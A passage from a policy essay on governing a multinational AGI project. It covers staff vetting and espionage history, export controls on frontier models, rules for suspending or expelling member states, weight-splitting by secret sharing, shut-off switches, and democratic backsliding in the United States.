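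The project should therefore keep decisions about access separate from criminal investigations. It could move a flagged employee to less sensitive work without announcing a suspicion and let him appeal to people from several countries. The appeal would be imperfect because he might not be allowed to see the evidence.

### Government staff and independent staff

A treaty could let each government lend its own officials to the project, or have the project hire individuals who work only for it. On paper, the United Nations uses the second method. Article 100 of its Charter bars the staff of the Secretariat, the UN's civil service, from seeking or receiving instructions from any government.

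Most Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat came on fixed-term secondments. Moscow decided who came and when they went home, and they had to hand over part of their UN salaries to their government. The US Senate's intelligence committee estimated in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet staff there were intelligence officers and that others assisted them. The estimate came from the Soviet Union's main rival, but Arkady Shevchenko, the highest-ranking Soviet official in the Secretariat until he defected in 1978, also described extensive spying there. Before defecting, he had been passing secrets to the CIA. An AGI project would give every member the same opportunity to recruit the others' staff, so Beijing might prefer to send people whose families stayed in China.

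Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in 1961 that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. The US government took a somewhat similar view. In the early 1950s, a Senate committee investigated American UN employees as suspected communists, and the Secretary-General dismissed several who had refused to answer its questions. From 1953, the US government checked the loyalty of Americans who worked at the UN or applied for jobs there. Democracies can interfere with an international civil service too, though these Americans could challenge the policy in US courts, and eventually won.

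The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows the weakness of secondment. Yakimetz, a Soviet employee of the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. His supervisors thought well of him, but the UN let his contract expire and barred him from its premises. In 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the decision. An engineer seconded to a joint AGI project would know that he could lose his job if he broke with his government, which would give him a strong reason to obey it.

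Independent contracts would be better for research posts. The project would advertise the jobs openly, pay staff directly and keep employing them if their governments objected. It could ban governments from taking any part of staff salaries. None of this would protect relatives at home, but staff would have less to lose by refusing an order.

But if Chinese engineers really were independent, Beijing couldn't rely on them to warn it that an American president was taking over the project. The founders could instead admit a small number of declared government observers, who would see the model specification, test the finished model and watch changes being approved, but wouldn't learn how to train it. Everyone would assume that the observers reported home, so nobody would need to determine whether they were agents.

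### Limiting what one person can do

Screening staff only when they are hired can't catch someone who becomes a danger later. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. Little evidence suggests that Pakistan sent him. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. That autumn he spent just over two weeks at Urenco's Dutch plant translating secret German centrifuge designs, although his clearance didn't cover such work. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported suspicions about Khan.

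Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and knowledge of the suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he hadn't received a proper summons. He helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Khan's employer might have stopped much of this by enforcing compartments, which limit each employee to the information his work requires. Compartments would be harder to enforce in an AGI project, where a researcher may need to know about the data, the code and the test results to find out why a model fails. Los Alamos faced the same problem. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed their work. The meetings probably helped them build the bomb sooner, but also let Fuchs learn more than his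 job required.

Under a two-person rule, nobody could copy weights or alter a training run alone. In the first row of the table above, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both agents is about 1 in 70,000, compared with 1 in 234 for one employee. With the government nominees in the last row, the chance that both are agents is about 1 in 230, and they would work for the same government. The project should therefore pair people from rival states for its most sensitive work. The rule wouldn't stop agents from passing on what they remember, and a second person who approves changes without understanding them provides little protection.

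Logs record who opened a file or changed a line of code. They help investigators find a saboteur and restore an earlier version of the model. They deter a spy less if he can fly home to a government that won't extradite him, so somebody has to read them quickly. AI could do that, but whoever trained it could teach it to overlook certain people.

Some safety measures also conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause and letting people raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. A foreign agent could use the pause to delay the project, and detailed security logs could reveal who had complained. The pause is still worth having, because a false alarm would delay work by only a few days and the project would soon notice someone who raised many of them. Security officers could withhold the logs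 from managers unless an independent panel agreed to release them.

### National rules on foreigners

The United States already bars some foreigners from its most sensitive laboratories. Ambrose (2024), of the American Institute of Physics, described a provision to exclude citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia from April 2025, unless they were also American citizens or permanent residents. The Biden administration had objected to an earlier version because the sites already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). The ban is now law, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defence bill for fiscal 2026 contained new limits on entry to Energy Department sites by nationals of the same four countries.

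The government can waive the laboratory ban for an individual. But the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires it to first certify to Congress that admitting the person serves national security and that he will learn nothing classified. Such a waiver could cover a visiting lecturer, but not a Chinese engineer whose job involved a joint project's secrets. If the project used one of these laboratories, Congress would have to change the law to let such engineers work there.

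On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed an embargo on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it also covered the company's own foreign employees, even those in the United States. The company switched the models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the Commerce Department had sent the rule in a private letter. The department eased some of the restrictions on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later.

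According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government issued the order after a company, reportedly Amazon, found what it considered a way around Fable's safeguards. The order wasn't a response to spying by staff, but it shows how much power a host government has over foreign staff. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also notes that letting a foreign employee use such a model can count as a "deemed export", even if the employee never leaves the country.

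A similar letter to a joint project in the United States could lock out the British and Japanese staff along with the Chinese, and leave Americans in sole control of the model for 18 days or longer. The treaty should therefore exempt cleared project staff from the host's export rules, and Congress would need to write the exemption into American law. The data centres could also stop automatically if staff from several members lost access at once. Washington would have good reason to want an exception for real emergencies, but the other members could reasonably insist that an emergency stop access for everyone, including the Americans.

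## Suspending or expelling a member that turns authoritarian or aggressive

Vetting and compartments protect a project against individual employees, but much less against a member state whose government changes its aims after a coup or an election. The other members might then want to suspend that state, which removes some of its rights until it reforms, or to expel it.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought provides for neither suspension nor expulsion. The founders could try to treat removal as a form of enforcement, but they would then be arguing about the rules and the member at the same time.

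A proper clause would settle what triggers a penalty, who judges, how many votes it takes, whether the accused can vote, and what the accused loses. Existing organisations have answered these questions very differently:

| Body | Trigger | Votes needed | Can the accused vote? | What it can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe | Serious violation of human rights or the rule of law | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority of all members | Yes | Representation, then membership |
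| European Union | Serious and persistent breach of the EU's values | Unanimity to find a breach, then a qualified majority to penalise it | No | Rights such as voting, but not membership |
| African Union | Unconstitutional change of government | Consensus of a 15-member council, or two-thirds if that fails | No | Participation in the Union's activities |
| MacAskill's draft | Not specified | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders, if removal counts as enforcement | Yes | Not specified |

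### How organisations have used these powers

The Council of Europe, whose members answer to the European Court of Human Rights, suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Russia gave notice on 15 March that it was leaving, and the other governments ended its membership the next day.

The Council of Europe had responded much less firmly to Russia's earlier aggression. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegates' voting rights. The delegates boycotted the Assembly, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution, which was about 7% of the Council's budget. The Assembly restored the delegates' rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

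Steininger (2021) found that the European, American and African human rights systems could all suspend or expel members but were reluctant to, for fear of the effect on the population and civil society. That fear was reasonable, since Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe means Russians can no longer take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since 16 September 2022.

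The EU can't expel a member, and it has never used Article 7 of its treaty to suspend a member's voting rights. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. The first stage requires only that four-fifths of the governments agree there is a clear risk of a serious breach. They held their eighth hearing in May 2025 and still hadn't voted by the end of that year. The later stage requires the other members to agree unanimously, and for years Hungary and Poland, which faced the same procedure, each promised to protect the other. The case against Poland ended in May 2024, after Polish voters had replaced their government.

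Withholding money was easier. In December 2022 the EU governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a separate regulation that requires only a qualified majority, usually 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the population. But a year later the European Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen money, one day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said it did so because Hungary had reformed its courts. Whether or not that was the real reason, a government that keeps its veto can respond to punishment by blocking decisions the other members want.

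The African Union suspends members more readily, probably because it is easy to tell when a coup happened and who carried it out. Between 2020 and 2023 it suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. It didn't suspend Chad in 2021, when the army installed the dead president's son.

Suspension from the African Union has a poor record of undoing coups. In Burkina Faso in 2015, the plotters gave up within about a week, though protesters and loyal army units probably deserve most of the credit. Elsewhere, coup leaders have often held an election, won it and brought their country back into the Union, even though its charter on democracy bars them from standing. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi did this in Egypt in 2014, and Brice Oligui Nguema did it in Gabon in 2025.

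In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas argue that whether an organisation with democratic commitments suspends a backsliding member depends partly on its rules and partly on geopolitics, because the remaining members shield important states, particularly those with a lot of oil. In an AGI project, data centres and chip factories would probably give members the same protection. The founders would find it much harder to suspend the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, than New Zealand.

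This pattern also makes it hard to tell whether suspension leads to reform. If organisations mostly punish weak states after coups, their record is weak evidence of how a rich, stable state that is becoming less democratic would respond.

### CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN let its agreements with Russia and Belarus run out. Its council announced this intention in June 2022, and the Russian agreement expired on 30 November 2024. Russia was only an observer, so CERN did not have to expel it. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow, and some Russian physicists stayed on by joining institutes in other countries.

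Russia is still one of the seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. ITER's founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Each member also makes parts of the reactor, and a Russian magnet nine metres across arrived in February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Without Russia, the other members would have had to find someone else to make the parts it had not yet delivered.

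Like ITER, an AGI project would depend on particular members, but it could set expiry dates, as CERN does. Members might receive staff posts, chips and access to models for one year at a time, with renewal requiring a vote by the other members. A hostile member would then need a majority to keep its access, whereas under an expulsion rule it would need only enough votes to block its removal. Founders would need equal votes on renewals, because otherwise the United States could use its 52% of the vote to let any member's access lapse.

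### Regime or conduct

A treaty could penalise a member for what kind of government it has or for what that government does. If the founders had already admitted autocracies, a penalty for becoming one would be hard to defend. Suppose China had a seat and New Zealand's government cancelled an election. If the board expelled New Zealand, it would be punishing the country for moving towards a kind of government the board had accepted in China.

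Even in a project made up of democracies, it is hard to say when a member began backsliding. A democracy index would provide a number, but it might come too late. V-Dem's scores describe each country on 31 December and come out the following March, so if a government began to dismantle its courts in January, the scores wouldn't reflect it for about 14 months, and an intelligence explosion could be over by then.

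An index also measures a country's loss of democracy regardless of who caused it. The largest one-year fall on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index since 1789 was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. A treaty that automatically expelled members whose scores collapsed would have expelled the Netherlands because it had been invaded.

Conduct is a better basis for punishment than form of government because the same rule can apply to China and New Zealand. The forbidden acts could include training a large model in secret, tampering with a shut-off switch, using the project's AI to persecute people, and attacking another country. Members would still dispute the facts and the definitions. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, three of the nine founders in MacAskill's draft, invaded Iraq in 2003 and maintained that UN resolutions permitted it. Even if Washington had no blocking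 share, the project could have penalised these three only if all six other founders agreed.

Governments are also unreliable judges of one another. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) note that India has joined China and Russia in the UN General Assembly to block efforts to sanction human rights violations in Iran. The independent panel that rules on persecution could also rule on the other forbidden acts, within a fixed number of days, and the board would choose only the penalty.

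A coup or an invasion does justify one automatic response. The project should immediately freeze the country's keys and its delegate's vote, without accusing anyone, and restore them when it is clear who governs. If soldiers have just arrested a prime minister, for example, the other members can't know who holds the keys. The Netherlands would have had good reason to want such a freeze when Germany invaded in 1940.

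### What an expelled state keeps

CERN lost little by letting Russian physicists go home with what they knew. A state expelled from an AGI project would keep any chips on its soil and its engineers' knowledge, which could be far more dangerous than what the physicists knew.

Suppose the project has computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, with half of it outside the United States and split equally among the eight smaller founders. Each would host the equivalent of 625,000 chips. If one of them seized its share, it could reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks. The 10 million figure is invented, but the example suggests that even a host with a modest share could quickly become a rival.

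Expulsion might also release the state from its promise not to train such models. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The other parties could condemn the withdrawal, but they couldn't take away North Korea's scientists or its reactor.

A treaty can make some duties outlast membership. Russia stayed bound by the European Convention on Human Rights for six months after its expulsion, and a member that withdraws from ITER still owes its share of the construction costs. An AGI treaty could likewise keep the limit on training runs and the right of inspection in force for years after membership ends. A former member might ignore both, but refusing to admit inspectors would at least be a clear violation.

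For most offences, suspension looks safer than expulsion. The project could take away a member's vote, its staff's access and its right to buy new chips, while the project's inspectors kept working in that country's data centres. Expelling the member would make sense mainly if it had already thrown the inspectors out.

### Splitting the weights

MacAskill's draft has three physical safeguards against a member that defects: shut-off switches, half of the computing power located outside the United States, and weights that would be split so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders consented.

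For the first safeguard, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of dividing a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. The engineers could encrypt the weights and divide the key, which is much shorter. They would treat the key as a number, choose a curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each founder one point on the curve.

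With a straight line, any two points show where it crosses the axis, but one point reveals nothing, because lines through it could cross anywhere. To require six founders, the engineers would use a polynomial of degree five:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any six of the nine points determine the curve and therefore *k*. Five points are compatible with every possible key, as long as the engineers do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

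This works well for stored weights. If New Zealand were expelled, its one point would be useless, and the others could encrypt the weights again with a new key. The United States would also hold only one point, so it would need five partners to recover the weights, while six of the other eight members could recover them without it.

But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, so once the AGI was running in an American data centre, usable weights would be on machines that American soldiers could surround. A government that controlled the building could ignore the project's limits on outgoing data and copy a two-terabyte model over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes.

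Engineers could have the chips decrypt the weights internally and never release them in readable form. This would slow a seizure, but the host would hold the chips and have plenty of money and unlimited time to attack them. Nobody has shown that such protection can withstand a major government that has the hardware.

### Switching off the host

The shut-off switches would have to work faster than the host could copy the model or disconnect them. A switch that stops a data centre when it receives a signal is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable. Bostrom's version, in which machines run only while enough countries keep sending signed messages, is harder to defeat because cutting the cable also stops the machines. To get around it, the host's engineers would have to alter the hardware or take the weights elsewhere.

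| Safeguard | Against an expelled small founder | Against the United States as host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split key for stored weights | Strong | Strong, unless it persuades five others |
| Split key once the model is running | Strong, if no copy runs on that founder's soil | Weak |
| Shut-off switches | Strong at first, if the project cancels the expelled state's own access | Useful for hours or days |
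| Computing power in other countries | Leaves the project most of its capacity | Leaves the others about half |

MacAskill suspects that the US government wouldn't accept switches on its data centres that other countries control. His milder alternative, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder a share of the chips and the ability to destroy that share. This would stop an American president from capturing the other founders' half of the computing power, but it would leave the American half running.

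The half outside the United States might be the most durable of the three safeguards. If Washington seized the project, six or more of the other founders could decrypt the stored weights and continue in their own data centres. That would leave two projects of similar size, which is far better for the smaller founders than having none. But the split would also start the kind of race the joint project was meant to prevent, and the United States could add whatever chips its companies and armed forces had.

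The other founders could improve their chances by insisting on keeping complete encrypted copies outside the United States and on practising a restart without American staff. The copies would be of little use if restarting the project depended on engineers in California.

### The largest member

With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any enforcement decision against itself, so the founders have particular reason to ask how likely the country is to act in a way that warrants one.

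V-Dem has published two accounts of the same data on the United States. Nord and colleagues describe the fastest dismantling of a democracy in modern history. They rank the United States 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th a year earlier, and find that legislative checks on the president are at their weakest in more than a century. By their figures, Hungary took more than four years under Viktor Orbán to decline as much. A more restrained statement from V-Dem's steering committee gives the United States 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.75, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62. Even so, only 36 of 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger fall.

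A White House spokeswoman called the finding "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization" (Connecticut Public, 2026). *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that some critics on the right call V-Dem "Soros-funded" because a foundation that George Soros started is one of its many funders. The others include the European Commission and the World Bank, and neither criticism identifies a mistake in the scores.

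A more serious criticism concerns the use of expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead at objective indicators and found little evidence of a recent worldwide decline. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, a conclusion that other political scientists dispute. But in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng say they don't claim that any individual country is miscoded, so their work is a reason to be cautious about global averages, not a defence of the American record.

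Other ratings point the same way, but the size of the fall varies. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares three of them:

| Rating of the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

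The scales differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a treaty that suspended any member whose score fell by a tenth in one year would have suspended the United States under V-Dem's index but not under the other two. A treaty tied to a fourth rating, the Polity Project, could have suspended it in 2020, when that project stopped counting it as a democracy. Members would fight hard over which index to write into the treaty, and any member later accused would attack the one chosen.

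Surveys of specialists also show a decline. About 600 American political scientists rated U.S. democracy 57 out of 100, down from 67 in December 2024, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were more encouraging. V-Dem's scores don't yet reflect them, because the election component is still based on the 2024 vote. *The 2026 US Midterms* (Kenworthy 2026) reports that courts ruled against the administration in all 30 election cases it counts, and that many of the judges were Republican appointees. Turnout was about 49%, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s. The Democrats won roughly 57% of House seats and 55% of Senate seats, which could restore some of the legislative checks that V-Dem found missing.

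One election doesn't settle the matter. Kenworthy still worries about rich donors and partisan redistricting, and Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), launched the same month, puts government accountability and media freedom in its most serious category of concern.

If the other founders had expelled the United States in March because of an index, they would have expelled a country whose voters were about to restrain their president. A temporary suspension would have been easier to reverse. But waiting eight months for the election would also have been unsafe if the project was close to AGI.

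Taking away the accused member's vote wouldn't be enough to make a penalty possible under MacAskill's voting rule. Without the American 52%, the other founders would have 15 of the remaining 48 percentage points, so they would need at least 17 more from outside the founding group to reach the two-thirds majority of 32. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, the other founders would still need more than 10. An autocracy that had bought the entire 23% could therefore protect an American president from punishment, perhaps in return for a favour.

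A simpler rule would let any six of the eight remaining founders suspend the ninth, regardless of how much equity they hold. The United States would have little reason to agree to this. The best chance of getting its agreement might be early, while neither American party knows who will be president when AGI arrives and each might want some protection against the other's candidate.

The United Kingdom could complicate such a vote. Nord and colleagues count it among the countries that have recently started to become less democratic, and its V-Dem score fell from 0.79 in 2015 to 0.69 in 2025. That is still well above the American score, but a government that feared being investigated itself might not want to set a precedent. Under the six-of-eight rule, Washington would need three founders on its side to avoid suspension.

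If the other members couldn't suspend the United States, they could leave together, taking their data centres, their pieces of the key and their part of the chip supply chain. ITER lets any member except the host, the EU, withdraw after ten years. The founders could similarly forbid only the United States to leave, though only the other members' computing power and chip factories would give Washington a practical reason to obey.

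### Whether the threat deters

A member that fears expulsion can behave better, or it can prepare to manage alone. Suppose it sees a chance *s* of expulsion, which would cost it *L* if it were unprepared and *K* if it had its own chips, engineers and models ready. Preparing costs *c*. It should prepare if

*s* × (*L* − *K*) > *c*

Suppose a member would lose 100 if expelled unprepared (*L*) and 40 if expelled prepared (*K*), and that preparing uses up 3 (*c*). It should then prepare once it sees more than a 5% chance of expulsion, and doing so weakens the threat. If breaking the rules would gain it 30 and carry a 50% chance of expulsion, an unprepared member should obey, because its expected loss is 50. A prepared member's expected loss is only 20, so it would do better to break the rules.

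These numbers are invented, but they show why vague triggers are dangerous. A member that knows exactly which acts lead to expulsion can keep *s* close to zero by avoiding them. A member that could be expelled for a bad score, or because the board's mood changed, has a reason to prepare even if it intends to keep every promise.

States have left organizations when they expected to be suspended or expelled. Greece, then under a military junta, withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969 just before a vote on suspending it, and returned after the junta fell in 1974. Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council a day before it was expelled in 2022. In West Africa, the bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after their coups, and threatened to use force in Niger. The three formed their own alliance in September 2023 and were still under military rule when they left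 ECOWAS in January 2025.

A treaty could make preparation harder by treating some of it as a breach, such as building undeclared data centres or moving chips out of inspected ones. It could also start with small penalties, so that a member would lose some votes or chips for a first offence and have little reason to leave.

The threat would still work best on members that couldn't build AGI alone. New Zealand would lose nearly everything by leaving and could do little to prepare. China could prepare if it kept a national programme. The United States would hardly need to, because half of the project's computers would already be on its territory.
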